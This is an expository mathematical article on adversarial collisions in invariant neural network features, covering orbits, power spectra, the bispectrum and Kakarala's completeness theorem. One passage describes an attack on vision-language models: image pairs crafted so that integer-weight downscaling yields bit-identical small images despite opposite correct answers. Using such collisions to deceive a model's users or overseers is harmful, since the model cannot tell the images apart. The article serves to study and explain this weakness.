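# Adversarial collisions in invariant feature representations of neural networks

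## Feature vectors, symmetry groups and collisions

Each layer of a neural network computes a list of numbers called a feature vector. The first layer computes its list from the input, such as a photograph, and each later layer computes its list from the one before. Two different inputs collide at a layer when they have exactly the same feature vector there. A collision is adversarial when the two inputs mean different things to a person. Adversarial collisions are worrying because anyone who finds such a pair can swap one input for the other and get the same response from the network. They are a particular concern in networks with an invariant representation, which are designed to make certain inputs collide, such as a photograph and the same photograph turned on its side, but may also cause collisions the designers did not intend.

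Classifiers need some collisions, since one with 1,000 classes has to give the same answer for an enormous number of photographs. Whether a collision is a defect depends on which inputs collide and at which layer. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) describe this with pre-images in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. The pre-image of an input at a given layer is the set of all inputs with the same feature vector there. Pre-images cannot shrink with depth, because two inputs that agree after layer three give layer four the same numbers. The pre-image should be large at the class label, but a cat and a lorry should not already share one at layer three. Ordinary parts of a network produce collisions. The common activation function ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, so inputs that differ only in how negative some number is produce the same output, and subsampling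 drops some of the numbers.

### Groups, orbits and invariants

Designers who want particular collisions usually specify them with a symmetry group, a set of transformations that includes doing nothing, the combination of any two members, and the reverse of each member. For example, the cyclic shifts of a signal with four entries form a group. A shift by one place moves every entry one step to the right and brings the last entry to the front. There are four shifts, by 0, 1, 2 and 3 places, and a shift by 1 followed by a shift by 3 restores the signal. A shift by s turns the signal x into the signal with entries x(n − s), where n runs from 0 to 3 and n − s is taken modulo 4. A rule like this, which specifies what each member of the group does to each signal, is called a group action.

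The orbit of a signal is the signal together with all its transformed copies. The orbit of (3,1,0,0) under the shifts is

(3,1,0,0), (0,3,1,0), (0,0,3,1), (1,0,0,3).

Some orbits are smaller: that of (1,0,1,0) has two members, and (1,1,1,1) is alone in its orbit. Every signal lies in exactly one orbit.

A different group gives different orbits. Reading (3,1,0,0) backwards from its first entry gives (3,0,0,1), which no shift can produce. Adding reflections to the shifts gives a group with eight members, which take (3,1,0,0) to eight different vectors, including (3,0,0,1). *Distribution-Free Symmetry Detection in Multi-Reference Alignment at Low SNR* (Sharon and Xu, 2026) treats both cases for signals of any length d, with d shifts in the cyclic group and 2d shifts and reflections in the dihedral group. The right group depends on the task. For example, a network that reads handwriting should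 not be invariant to reflections, because it has to distinguish b from d.

A function is invariant under a group if it has the same value on every member of an orbit. The sum of the entries is invariant under shifts (it is 4 throughout the orbit above), and so is the largest entry, 3. A map is equivariant if its output transforms in step with its input. Subtract from each entry its left neighbour, for example: (3,1,0,0) becomes (3,−2,−1,0), and the shifted signal (0,3,1,0) becomes (0,3,−2,−1), which is the earlier output shifted by one. Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, write the condition as

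Φ(T x) = T′ Φ(x),

where Φ is the layer, T is what a member of the group does to inputs and T′ is what the same member does to outputs. Invariance is the special case in which T′ does nothing.

Invariance alone is easy to achieve, since a function that returns 7 for every input is invariant under every group. Completeness is harder, because a complete invariant f has f(x) = f(y) only when some member of the group turns x into y. *A General Framework for Robust G-Invariance in G-Equivariant Networks* (Sanborn and Miolane, 2023) describes such an invariant as removing the effect of the group and keeping everything else about the signal. The sum of the entries is not complete under shifts, because (4,0,0,0) and (3,1,0,0) both add up to 4 but are not shifts of each other. The sum and the maximum together are not complete either, because (3,0,1,0) has the same sum and maximum as (3,1,0,0), and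 even the same four entries, but is not a shift of it.

Listing a signal's whole orbit and returning the member that comes last in dictionary order gives a complete invariant by brute force, but the result is discontinuous. The signal (2,1,2,0) is returned unchanged, whereas raising its third entry to 2.01 gives (2.01,0,2,1). Such jumps make this a poor layer for a network that learns by small adjustments, so the interest is in complete invariants with smooth formulas. One of these is the bispectrum, which is computed from the Fourier transform.

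### What a shift does to the Fourier coefficients

The discrete Fourier transform rewrites a signal of N entries as a sum of N waves. Its coefficients are

X(k) = Σ x(n) e^(−2πikn/N), summed over n = 0, …, N − 1,

for k = 0, …, N − 1. Each X(k) is a complex number. Its size gives the strength of the wave that completes k cycles over the length of the signal, and its angle, the phase, gives the position of that wave. With N = 4 the factor e^(−2πi/4) is just −i, so the sums are easy to do by hand, and (3,1,0,0) has the coefficients 4, 3 − i, 2 and 3 + i.

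Now shift the signal by s places. The new coefficient is Σ x(n − s) e^(−2πikn/N), and the substitution m = n − s turns it into

e^(−2πiks/N) · Σ x(m) e^(−2πikm/N) = e^(−2πiks/N) X(k).

The shift multiplies each coefficient by a number of size 1, which rotates the coefficient about the origin without changing its size. For (0,3,1,0) the coefficients are 4, −1 − 3i, −2 and −1 + 3i, which are the original coefficients multiplied by 1, −i, −1 and i. The squared sizes are 16, 10, 4 and 10 both before and after the shift. In *Bispectrum Inversion with Application to Multireference Alignment*, Bendory, Boumal and colleagues (2017) use this identity to recover a signal from many noisy copies, each shifted by an unknown amount.

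The group therefore changes only the phases, so discarding them gives an invariant, but it also loses much of what distinguishes one signal from another. The mirror image (3,0,0,1) has the coefficients 4, 3 + i, 2 and 3 − i, which have the same four sizes as those of (3,1,0,0), although the two signals lie in different orbits. To separate them, an invariant has to cancel the rotations that a shift causes and still keep some of the phase.

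### Orbit distance and near-collisions

Entry by entry, (3,1,0,0) and (0,0,3,1) are √20 apart, or about 4.47. For anyone who regards shifted signals as the same, they should be at distance zero. The orbit distance does this by letting the group bring the two signals as close together as it can:

d(x, y) = the minimum, over all members g of the group, of ‖x − g y‖.

Cahill, Iverson and colleagues (2026), in *Approximation theorems in bilipschitz invariant theory*, use the smallest distance between points of two orbits as the standard measure of how far apart the orbits are. For the orbits of (3,1,0,0) and (3,0,1,0), it is √2, about 1.41, because the other three shifts give larger distances. When there are infinitely many transformations, as with all rotations, the existence of a smallest value has to be proved. *Bi-Lipschitz Quotient embedding for Euclidean Group actions on Data* (2024) proves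 it for closed groups of Euclidean motions and shows that the smallest value is a metric on the orbits.

Given a distance between input orbits and a distance between feature vectors, a near-collision is a pair of inputs with a large orbit distance and almost the same feature vector. Unlike exact collisions, near-collisions come in degrees, and how close the feature vectors must be to count as "almost the same" depends on what the next layer does with a small difference.

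Language models seem to have hardly any exact collisions. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that the usual kind of transformer gives any two different prompts different final hidden states, unless its weights belong to a set of measure zero, which random initialisation and gradient descent avoid with probability one. To prove this, they fixed two prompts and treated the squared distance between their hidden states as a function of the weights. This function is real-analytic, so it is zero either everywhere or only on a set of measure zero, and a single choice of weights that separates the prompts rules out the first case. There are finitely many prompts up to a given length, so the union of these sets over all pairs still has measure zero. They also tested 100,000 prompts, which form around 5 billion pairs, and found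 no collisions. The smallest distance between two prompts rose from 0.001 in the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B to 0.620 in its last.

This theorem concerns real numbers, but computers store numbers to finite precision. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) repeats this caveat when it extends the result to the models' output probabilities. Once prompts are long enough, there are more possible texts than a hidden state of fixed size can represent, so some of them must collide. For images, the theorem fails even with exact real numbers. A continuous map into a space of fewer dimensions always sends some different inputs to the same output, whatever the weights, and an image classifier turns a hundred thousand or more pixel values into perhaps 1,000 scores.

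### Why no later layer can undo a collision

If F is the network up to the layer where x and x′ collide, and h is everything after it, then F(x) = F(x′) and so h(F(x)) = h(F(x′)). This holds for every h, so the two outputs remain equal even if someone adds layers on top, trains them for longer or replaces them with a much better model. If the correct outputs for x and x′ are a distance Δ apart, at least one of the two answers is wrong by Δ/2 or more. *Ontic state recovery through prediction* (2026) proves the corresponding bound for families of inputs that share a feature vector.

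Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Interface Aliases*, produced collisions of this kind in working vision-language models, which answer questions about images. These systems shrink an image before the model receives it. The shrinking software stores its filter weights as whole numbers, so certain patterns of whole-number pixel changes cancel to exactly zero in the small version. Cakiroglu and colleagues wrote a program that looks for such patterns and uses them to draw a visible mark that changes the correct answer. The two full-size images then have opposite correct answers, but their small versions are bit-for-bit identical. This worked for 17 of the 20 shrinking configurations they screened. When they tested 18 of these pairs on a model, its scores for the two images were identical in every pair, whereas the scores differed in all 18 control pairs.

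On such a pair, a model that judges whether a statement about the image is correct will average exactly 50% accuracy, and longer reasoning cannot change that. A near-collision does not impose this limit. Cakiroglu and colleagues also tried 72 patterns rounded from fractional solutions, for which about 1% of the numbers in the small version still differed. If the processing is deterministic, one differing number is enough for some classifier to tell the two images apart every time, even if the classifier in use does not.

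If two images have exactly the same features at some layer, the network can distinguish them only with information from another source, such as a new crop at higher resolution or a connection that carries the raw image past that layer.

### Two kinds of adversarial example

An "adversarial example" usually means an input that someone has changed so slightly that its true label stays the same, but the model's answer changes. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) calls this a perturbation-based adversarial example. Its counterpart is the invariance-based adversarial example, an input whose content has changed enough to change its true label, while the model's features or prediction stay the same. An adversarial collision is an invariance-based example in which the features are exactly the same.

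Their illustration is a classifier for handwritten digits that first turns every pixel brighter than one half white and every other pixel black. This step can make a 1 and a 4 identical. Suppose a white 1 on a black background is given the extra strokes of a 4, drawn in grey at 49% brightness. A person reads a 4, but the threshold turns the grey strokes black and the network receives the original 1, so this is an invariance-based example. If the strokes were at 51% instead, they would survive the threshold and the network would answer 4. Nobody would notice the strokes being dimmed from 51% to 49%, but the network's answer would change to 1, so the dimmed image is also a perturbation-based example.

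Both routes end at the same picture and differ only in their starting point. Jacobsen and colleagues had made this point in general form in their 2018 paper. Making a classifier resistant to small perturbations does not necessarily remove collisions, or vice versa. A classifier that gives every input the same answer is unaffected by small perturbations, but all of its inputs collide. The thresholding classifier is a milder case. It resists perturbations very well because most small changes to a digit never cross the threshold, but it confuses the 1 with the faint 4.

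Researchers can search for the two failures with similar tools. In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) look for invariances by changing an image's representation at an early stage as much as possible while holding the activity of a later unit fixed. To find adversarial sensitivity, they change the later unit's activity while changing the early representation as little as possible.

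### Group-equivariant networks

An ordinary convolutional network slides each filter over every position in the image, which makes it equivariant to translations but not to rotations. The networks that Cohen and Welling introduced also apply each filter in every pose, for instance in all four orientations 90 degrees apart. Each filter then yields four response maps, one per orientation, which together form a feature map over the group. When the image turns by 90 degrees, each response map turns with it and becomes the map for the next orientation. Later layers repeat the procedure on this larger feature map. At the end, G-pooling reduces the responses over the group to invariant numbers, usually by taking the maximum.

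If a filter covers the whole image and the group contains only the four rotations, the filter's feature map is four numbers. If an image has the responses (3,1,0,0), a quarter turn changes them to (0,3,1,0). A small equivariant network therefore pools over a four-entry signal that shifts cyclically with each quarter turn of the image.

If an equivariant layer gives x and y the same features, their features still match after both inputs are rotated in the same way. Cohen and Welling count this in favour of the design, because a network that has learned to treat two inputs as the same in one pose treats them as the same in every pose. This also applies to harmful collisions, so an attacker who finds one in a single pose doesn't have to search for it in the others.

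Where the pooling happens also matters. On a set of randomly rotated handwritten digits, Cohen and Welling measured an error of 5.03% for an ordinary convolutional network, 3.21% for an equivariant network that pooled over rotations after every layer, and 2.28% for one that pooled only after the last convolution. They had expected early pooling to hurt performance because once the features are invariant, a later layer can no longer check whether the parts of a digit have the right orientation relative to one another. Digits that differ only in that respect have already collided. Pooling at the end avoids this loss, but taking the maximum still reduces four numbers to one, so (3,1,0,0), (3,0,1,0) and (3,3,3,3) all become 3.

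## From max pooling to the bispectrum

An equivariant network usually ends by taking a maximum over the group. Three short signals are enough to show what this loses:

a = (3,1,0,0), b = (3,0,1,0), c = (3,0,0,1).

Each of a, b and c contains one 3, one 1 and two 0s. These numbers can be arranged in twelve orders, which form three orbits under cyclic shifts, depending on whether the 1 is one, two or three places to the right of the 3. Every arrangement is therefore a shift of exactly one of a, b and c, and a complete invariant must give these three different values.

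All three have the same maximum and the same mean, and the same value of any other function that depends only on which numbers occur. Such functions are invariant under all 24 permutations of the four places, only four of which are shifts. *The Selective G-Bispectrum and its Inversion* (Mataigne, Mathe and colleagues, 2024) calls max pooling excessively invariant because scrambling all the pixels of an image doesn't change its maximum.

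### The power spectrum and mirror images

The Fourier coefficients of b are 4, 2, 4 and 2, so its power spectrum, the list of their squared magnitudes, is (16,4,16,4). The power spectrum of a is (16,10,4,10), which distinguishes a from b but not from its mirror image c, whose power spectrum is the same.

The same confusion appears without any Fourier transform. The autocorrelation of a signal is

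A(s) = Σ x(n) x(n + s), summed over n,

with n + s taken modulo N. It multiplies the signal by a shifted copy of itself and adds up the products, and its Fourier transform is the power spectrum. For a, the values A(0) to A(3) are 10, 3, 0 and 3, and for c they are the same, because 3 times 1 is 3 whichever of the two numbers stands on the left. *On the determination of sets by their triple correlation* (2006) deals with the same difficulty for sets of points on a cyclic group. If one counts how often each pattern of two points occurs in a set, reflecting the set leaves the counts unchanged. They do not determine the set even for someone who is happy to ignore reflections, so patterns of three points are the first interesting case.

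The power spectrum also merges signals that are not mirror images. If the magnitudes stay at 4, √10, 2 and √10, the signal has the same power spectrum as a whatever the phase of X(1). X(3) must be the conjugate of X(1) so that the signal stays real. With all phases at zero, the signal is about (3.08, 0.50, −0.08, 0.50), which is not a shift of a or of c. *The bispectrum as a source of phase-sensitive invariants for Fourier descriptors* (Kakarala, 2009) gives a three-dimensional example of two visibly different shapes that have identical power spectra but are not rotations of each other.

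No shift-invariant polynomial of degree two or less in a signal's entries can distinguish the signal from its mirror image. Averaging such a polynomial over all N shifts leaves it unchanged, but turns every product x(m)x(n) into A(n − m)/N and every single entry into the mean. The polynomial is therefore a combination of autocorrelations, the mean and a constant, which are all the same for a signal and its mirror image. Separating a from c with a shift-invariant polynomial thus requires at least degree three. Sanborn and Miolane cite the result from invariant theory that degree three is also enough, apart from exceptional signals.

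### The triple correlation

The triple correlation multiplies a signal by two shifted copies of itself:

T(s, t) = Σ x(n) x(n + s) x(n + t), summed over n.

At offsets (1,1) the sum is Σ x(n) x(n + 1)², which squares the right-hand value in each pair of neighbours. In a, the 1 follows the 3, so the sum is 3 × 1² = 3. In c, the 3 follows the 1, because the last and first places are neighbours on a cycle, so the sum is 1 × 3² = 9. In b, the 3 and the 1 are not neighbours, so the sum is 0. The sum therefore separates all three signals. It is also invariant to shifts, because shifting the signal by r replaces n with n − r in all three factors, which only reorders the terms.

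Squaring helps here only because 3 and 1 are different numbers. If every entry is 0 or 1, squaring changes nothing, so T(s, s) equals A(s) and only unequal offsets can add information. For example, on a cycle of seven places, a signal with 1s at places 0, 1 and 3 has the same autocorrelation as its mirror image, which has 1s at 0, 2 and 3. But T(1, 3) differs between them. It counts the places n for which n, n + 1 and n + 3 all hold a 1, and there is one such place in the original and none in the mirror image.

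### The bispectrum

The bispectrum is the Fourier transform of the triple correlation, taken over both offsets. Substituting the definition of T and carrying out the sums over s and t separately gives, for a real signal,

B(k, m) = X(k) X(m) X*(k + m),

where the asterisk means the complex conjugate and k + m is taken modulo N. A shift by s places multiplies the three factors by

e^(−2πiks/N) · e^(−2πims/N) · e^(+2πi(k+m)s/N) = 1,

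so the bispectrum does not change. Some of the phase survives, however. The phase of B(1,1) is twice the phase of X(1) minus the phase of X(2), so it records where the wave with one cycle lies relative to the wave with two. A shift moves both waves together and leaves their relative position alone.

For a, B(1,1) is (3 − i)² × 2 = 16 − 12i, and for c it is 16 + 12i. The two numbers have the same size, 20, and opposite phases. The triple correlation leads to the same values. Its non-zero entries for a are T(0,0) = 28, T(0,1) = T(1,0) = 9, T(0,3) = T(3,0) = 3, T(1,1) = 3 and T(3,3) = 9, and the Fourier sum at (1,1) is

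28 − 18i + 6i − 3 − 9 = 16 − 12i.

In c the 3s and 9s change places, which reverses the sign of the imaginary part.

| | a = (3,1,0,0) | b = (3,0,1,0) | c = (3,0,0,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Mean | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Power spectrum | 16, 10, 4, 10 | 16, 4, 16, 4 | 16, 10, 4, 10 |
| Triple correlation T(1,1) | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| Bispectrum B(1,1) | 16 − 12i | 16 | 16 + 12i |

The bispectrum also contains the power spectrum. As Kakarala points out, setting one frequency to zero gives B(k,0) = X(0)|X(k)|², so dividing by X(0) gives the squared magnitudes if the entries of the signal do not add up to zero.

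### Rebuilding a signal from its bispectrum

The most direct way to show that an invariant is complete is to rebuild the signal from it. In *Selective Disk Bispectrum*, Lantow and Miolane (2025) credit the step-by-step method for the bispectrum to a 1989 paper by Georgios Giannakis. When N is 4, the method needs only four of the sixteen entries. For the signal a, these are B(0,0) = 64, B(0,1) = 40, B(1,1) = 16 − 12i and B(1,2) = 16 − 12i.

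1. B(0,0) is |X(0)|² X(0), so X(0) is the cube root of 64, which is 4.
2. B(0,1) is X(0)|X(1)|², so |X(1)|² is 40/4 = 10. This gives the size of X(1) but not its phase. Set the phase to zero for now, so that X(1) = √10.
3. Dividing B(1,1) by X(1)² and taking the conjugate gives X(2) = 1.6 + 1.2i.
4. Dividing B(1,2) by X(1)X(2) and taking the conjugate gives X(3) ≈ 0.89 + 3.04i.

These four coefficients do not yet belong to a real signal, which would have a real X(2) and an X(3) equal to the conjugate of X(1). The phase chosen in step 2 was arbitrary, and a different choice changes the later coefficients too. Adding an angle φ to the phase of X(1) adds 2φ to that of X(2) and 3φ to that of X(3). At present X(2) has a phase of about 36.87 degrees, so it becomes real only if 2φ + 36.87° is a multiple of 180°. The solutions are φ = 71.57°, 161.57°, 251.57° and 341.57°, and with each of them X(3)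 is also the conjugate of X(1). The four angles give the signals

(1,0,0,3), (0,0,3,1), (0,3,1,0) and (3,1,0,0),

which are exactly the orbit of a. The phase that the bispectrum leaves open is the choice of shift and nothing more. Mataigne and colleagues, who spell out this last step, take the angle between 0° and 360°/N, so their algorithm would return (1,0,0,3). Starting from the four corresponding entries for c, the same steps lead to the orbit of c.

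The method divides by coefficients it has just recovered, so it fails if one is zero, and a very small one magnifies any error in the input.

### Kakarala's completeness theorem

A short argument covers cyclic groups of every size. Suppose that x and y have the same bispectrum and that none of the Fourier coefficients X(k) of x is zero. The entry B(0,0) shows that X(0) = Y(0), and the entries B(k,0) then show that |X(k)| = |Y(k)| for every k. So the ratio u(k) = Y(k)/X(k) always has size 1. Equality of the other entries means that

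u(k) u(m) = u(k + m) for all k and m.

It follows that u(k) is the k-th power of u(1). Frequencies wrap round at N, so u(1) to the power N equals u(0), which is 1. The only complex numbers whose N-th power is 1 are e^(−2πis/N) for s = 0, …, N − 1, so u(1) is one of them. Shifting x by s places multiplies each X(k) by the k-th power of this number, so y is a shift of x.

Ramakrishna Kakarala proved the general result in his 1992 doctoral thesis for every compact group, which includes all finite groups and continuous ones such as the rotations of three-dimensional space. Let x be a signal on the group, a function that assigns a number to each member. If every Fourier coefficient of x is an invertible matrix, then another signal has the same bispectrum as x if and only if some member of the group turns x into it. For cyclic groups the coefficients are single numbers, so "invertible" means "not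 zero". The theorem also holds for the triple correlation, because the Fourier transform between the two loses no information. *The skew spectrum of functions on finite groups and their homogeneous spaces* (2007) notes that higher-order spectra could be defined, but that there is no reason to do so because the bispectrum is already complete.

Signals that violate the condition form a set of measure zero, and Mataigne and colleagues point out that an arbitrarily small change to any of them restores it. Sanborn and Miolane use the same reasoning to argue that real images will meet the condition with probability one because they contain noise. This argument applies to random signals, but very regular signals can still violate the condition, such as (1,0,1,0), for which X(1) = 0.

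Without the condition, recovering the signal can require higher-order autocorrelations. According to *Reconstructing Gridded Data from Higher Autocorrelations* (2025), autocorrelations up to order 3r + 3 always determine rational-valued data on an r-dimensional grid up to translation, while those up to order 3r + 2 are not enough in some cases. For a one-dimensional signal, this means going up to order six.

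### Groups whose members do not commute

Shifts commute, since shifting by 1 and shifting by 2 have the same combined effect in either order. In many other groups the order matters. For example, rotating a photograph by 90 degrees and then flipping it left to right gives a different picture from flipping it first. The ordinary Fourier transform cannot capture this difference, because it represents each shift at each frequency by one complex number, and the product of two complex numbers is the same in either order.

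A representation ρ of a group of transformations assigns a matrix ρ(g) to each transformation g so that ρ(gh) = ρ(g)ρ(h). Multiplying the matrices therefore corresponds to combining the transformations. Some representations are made up of smaller ones, and a single change of basis splits all their matrices into the same pattern of smaller blocks along the diagonal, with zeros everywhere else. A representation that cannot be split this way is called an irreducible representation, or irrep.

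Irreps play the role of frequencies. The cyclic group of order four has four 1-by-1 irreps, one for each wave. The group of the eight rotations and reflections of a square has five irreps, four of size 1 by 1 and one of size 2 by 2. The 2-by-2 irrep consists of the usual matrices for these rotations and reflections. For any finite group, the squares of the irreps' sizes add up to the number of group members, which for the square's group gives 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 4 = 8.

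The Fourier coefficient for an irrep ρ is itself a matrix,

X(ρ) = Σ x(g) ρ(g)†, summed over the group,

where † means the conjugate transpose. The signal need not be an image. Kakarala gives the example of a survey that asks people to rank n items. Its results are a signal on the group of all n! orderings, whose value at each ordering is the number of people who chose it.

When a member h of the group acts on the signal, it multiplies X(ρ) on the right by ρ(h)†. We can choose the irreps so that ρ(h) is always unitary, the matrix counterpart of a complex number of size 1. The matrices X(ρ)X(ρ)† are therefore invariant, and they form the power spectrum of the group. Like the power spectrum for shifts, it does not capture how the coefficients for different irreps are aligned.

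The bispectrum again multiplies two coefficients and uses others to cancel the effect of the group. It multiplies them with the tensor product ⊗, which gives a matrix containing every product of an entry of the first matrix with an entry of the second. The action of h multiplies X(ρ₁) ⊗ X(ρ₂) by the conjugate transpose of ρ₁(h) ⊗ ρ₂(h). The matrices ρ₁(h) ⊗ ρ₂(h) also form a representation, but usually a reducible one, so no single Fourier coefficient can cancel them. The Clebsch–Gordan matrix C is the change of basis that splits them into irreps. It depends on ρ₁ and ρ₂ but not on h, and physicists use it in calculations with angular momentum. For example, the irreps of the rotations of three-dimensional space have sizes 1, 3, 5 and so on, and the tensor product of two irreps of size 3 is a 9 by 9 matrix that splits into blocks of sizes 1, 3 and 5.

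With the Fourier coefficients for those irreps in the matching blocks, everything that h contributes cancels. The bispectrum is

B(ρ₁, ρ₂) = [X(ρ₁) ⊗ X(ρ₂)] C [⊕ X(ρ)†] C†,

where ⊕ means placing the matrices X(ρ)† along the diagonal, one block for each irrep in the product. On a cyclic group, multiplying the waves k and m gives the wave k + m. C is then the number 1, and the formula reduces to X(k)X(m)X*(k + m).

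The proof of completeness has the same outline as the proof for shifts, with matrices in place of the ratios u(k). If two signals have the same bispectrum, their coefficients differ by one unitary matrix per irrep, and these matrices combine under tensor products as the irreps do. Kakarala uses duality theory, which recovers a group from its representations, to show that these matrices must come from an element of the group.

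A proof that a signal is determined does not provide a way to recover it. Kondor (2007), in *A novel set of rotationally and translationally invariant features for images*, warns that without commutativity there may be no algorithm for doing so. Kakarala later gave one for three-dimensional rotations.

### The selective bispectrum

The bispectrum has a matrix with (d₁d₂)² entries for each pair of irreps of sizes d₁ and d₂. Together, these matrices have |G|² entries, where |G| is the number of elements in the group. For the octahedral group, which consists of the 24 rotations of a cube, that is 576 entries. The triple correlation also has |G|² values, and each is a sum over the whole group, so computing it directly takes on the order of |G|³ operations, compared with |G| for max pooling.

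Most of the bispectrum is redundant. Rebuilding the signal a took only four of its sixteen entries, because each supplied one new coefficient. Mataigne and colleagues extend the idea to other finite groups. Their algorithm uses a Kronecker table, which lists the irreps contained in the tensor product of each pair of irreps. It first keeps the entry for the trivial irrep ρ₀, which maps every group element to 1, and this gives X(ρ₀). It then picks a starting irrep ρ₁ and keeps B(ρ₀, ρ₁), which gives X(ρ₁) up to an unknown unitary matrix, and B(ρ₁, ρ₁), which gives the coefficient of every irrep in ρ₁ ⊗ ρ₁. After that, it repeatedly finds two irreps already on its list whose product contains a missing one and keeps the bispectral matrix for that pair, until the list stops growing.

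For the octahedral group, whose irreps have sizes 1, 3, 3, 2 and 1, four of the 25 matrices are enough. The product of the first irrep of size 3 with itself contains every irrep except the last one of size 1, and the product of the two irreps of size 3 contains that one. The four matrices have 1, 9, 81 and 81 entries. *bispectrum* (Mathe, Mataigne and colleagues, 2026) gives the total as 172 numbers, compared with 576 for all 25 matrices.

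The choice of starting irrep affects whether the invariant is complete. On a cyclic group with eight members, starting at frequency 2 reaches only the even frequencies, so the invariant would be incomplete. Starting at frequency 1 reaches all eight.

The selective bispectrum is usually described as reducing the size from order |G|² to order |G|. For commutative groups it has exactly |G| numbers. Mathe and colleagues count 128 for the cyclic group of order 128, against 8,256 for the full bispectrum after removing duplicates. For other groups, Mataigne and colleagues prove that the number of matrices is at most |G|, but each matrix may have many entries. The 172 numbers for the octahedral group are about seven times its 24 members, and the dihedral groups, the rotations and reflections of regular polygons, need about four numbers per member. The saving is still large for big groups. When a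 fast Fourier transform exists for the group, the computing time falls to the order of |G| log |G|.

The algorithm runs on any finite group, but its result is not guaranteed to be complete. Mataigne and colleagues prove completeness for all finite commutative groups and all dihedral groups, and sketch a proof for the octahedral group and the full octahedral group, which adds reflections and has 48 members. The full octahedral group needs 6 of the 100 matrices. All these results assume real signals with invertible Fourier coefficients. Reconstruction is less explicit for dihedral groups than for shifts. Kakarala's theorem guarantees that a valid choice exists for the unknown unitary matrix, but the paper gives no easy way to compute it.

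### From time series to images on a disk

The statistician John Tukey wrote about the spectra of higher moments of random time series in 1953. The power spectrum fully describes the fluctuations of a Gaussian series, so statisticians used the bispectrum to detect departures from the Gaussian model. Astrophysicists later applied it to the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the early universe.

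In optics, the aim was to reconstruct images. Bartelt and colleagues (1984) proved that the triple correlation determines every image of finite size up to translation. Yellott and Iverson (1992) gave a new proof in *Uniqueness properties of higher-order autocorrelation functions*. If two images have the same triple correlation, then near frequency zero their Fourier transforms differ only by the phase factor of a translation. The Fourier transform of a finite image is so smooth that its values near zero determine it everywhere, so the two images are translations of each other.

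This argument needs no condition on zero coefficients, unlike the theorem for cyclic shifts, because a finite image on an empty background has a continuous range of frequencies. A signal that wraps round has only N frequencies, and a zero coefficient at one of them can break the relations between the others. Yellott and Iverson also showed that the result fails for some infinite and periodic images. Padding a signal with zeros would avoid the problem for ordinary translations, but an equivariant network's responses to the four quarter turns form a cycle, so the condition still applies to them.

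Giannakis's 1989 reconstruction falls between these two papers, and Mathe and colleagues credit him as the first to observe that a small selection of entries is enough. Kakarala's thesis followed in 1992. In 2007 Kondor applied the theory for non-commutative groups to flat images. Rotations and translations of the plane form a group that is not compact and has complicated representations, so he projected each image onto a sphere. Near the pole, turning the sphere about its axis rotates the image, and tilting the sphere translates it.

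An image on a sphere assigns numbers to points on the sphere rather than to elements of the rotation group, so its Fourier coefficients are vectors, while the theorem requires invertible matrices. Kakarala states that the bispectrum is complete on the sphere and similar spaces. Kondor says that the coefficients' lack of full rank destroys the uniqueness result, though the bispectrum remains very informative in practice. Mathe and colleagues also say that the theorem does not apply directly.

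Mathe and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that their own selection of invariants on the sphere is complete. They tested this by reconstructing 32 signals from 380 numbers each, and every reconstruction matched the original up to a rotation. Mirror images need care here too, because at low frequencies every spherical entry is the same for a picture and its reflection. The first entry that differs combines the harmonics of degrees 2, 3 and 4. A selection that left out all the entries that differ would give a picture and its reflection the same values, just as the power spectrum does for a and c.

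A flat image that rotates about its centre does not fit the theorem either, since a rotation can move a pixel around its circle but never to a different radius. Zhao and Singer proposed a disk bispectrum for such images in 2014, for work with electron microscopes. It was very large, and nobody had shown how to invert it until Lantow and Miolane did so in 2025. They describe an image by disk harmonics, patterns that combine a wave around the centre with a profile along the radius. The coefficient a(n,k) belongs to the wave with n cycles and the k-th radial profile, and a rotation by φ multiplies it by e^(inφ) whatever the profile. The selective disk bispectrum consists of the products

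a(0,1)² a*(0,k) and a(1,1) a(n,1) a*(n + 1,k).

The angular frequencies balance in each product, so the rotation cancels. The reconstruction proceeds as it did for shifts. It finds the coefficients with n = 0, sets the phase of a(1,1) to zero, and obtains each remaining coefficient with one division. It skips the final search for valid angles because every phase of a(1,1) corresponds to a rotation of the disk.

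The proof requires a(n,1) to be non-zero for every n below the highest angular frequency, and it guarantees recovery of the image only up to the finest detail the chosen harmonics can describe. The selection reduces 152,025 numbers to 97 for an image of 28 by 28 pixels, and 351 to 9 for an image of 8 by 8 pixels. The selected numbers are invariant to rotation about the centre but not to reflection or translation, so Lantow and Miolane recommend them for pictures of a single centred object, such as a cell under a microscope.

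## Distinct inputs with identical bispectra

Kakarala's completeness theorem does not cover cyclic signals with a zero Fourier coefficient. On the cyclic group of order four, a single zero is enough to make signals from different orbits collide. Consider the signals

x(j) = m + cos(πj/2 + φ), for j = 0, 1, 2, 3,

with a fixed mean m and any angle φ. Their Fourier coefficients are

X(0) = 4m, X(1) = 2e^(iφ), X(2) = 0, X(3) = 2e^(−iφ).

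An entry of the bispectrum could depend on φ only if it multiplied X(1) or X(3) by itself. The third factor is then X(2) = 0, so B(1,1) and B(3,3) are zero. φ cancels in the other entries. For example, B(0,1) = X(0)|X(1)|² = 16m and B(1,3) = X(1)X(3)X*(0) = 16m. The sixteen entries are therefore 64m³ once, 16m six times and 0 nine times, whatever φ is.

With m = 1, the angle φ = 0 gives the signal (2, 1, 0, 1) and φ = π/4 gives about (1.71, 0.29, 0.29, 1.71). Shifting a signal by one place changes φ by π/2, so these two signals are not shifts of each other. Two signals whose angles differ by Δ are √8·|sin(Δ/2)| apart. Shifting cannot reduce Δ below π/4 for this pair, so the distance between their orbits is about 1.08. Max pooling usually loses far more information than the bispectrum, but it separates this pair because the maxima are 2 and 1.71.

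The ratio u(2) = Y(2)/X(2) is now 0/0, so the proof of the theorem no longer restricts u(1) to the four roots of 1 that correspond to shifts, and u(1) can be any complex number of size 1. *Orbit recovery for band-limited functions* (Edidin and Satriano, 2023) gives a similar example for rotations of a circle. If a function on the circle contains only the frequencies 0, 1 and 3, its bispectrum determines the size of each coefficient but not the relative phase of the last two, because frequency 2 is missing.

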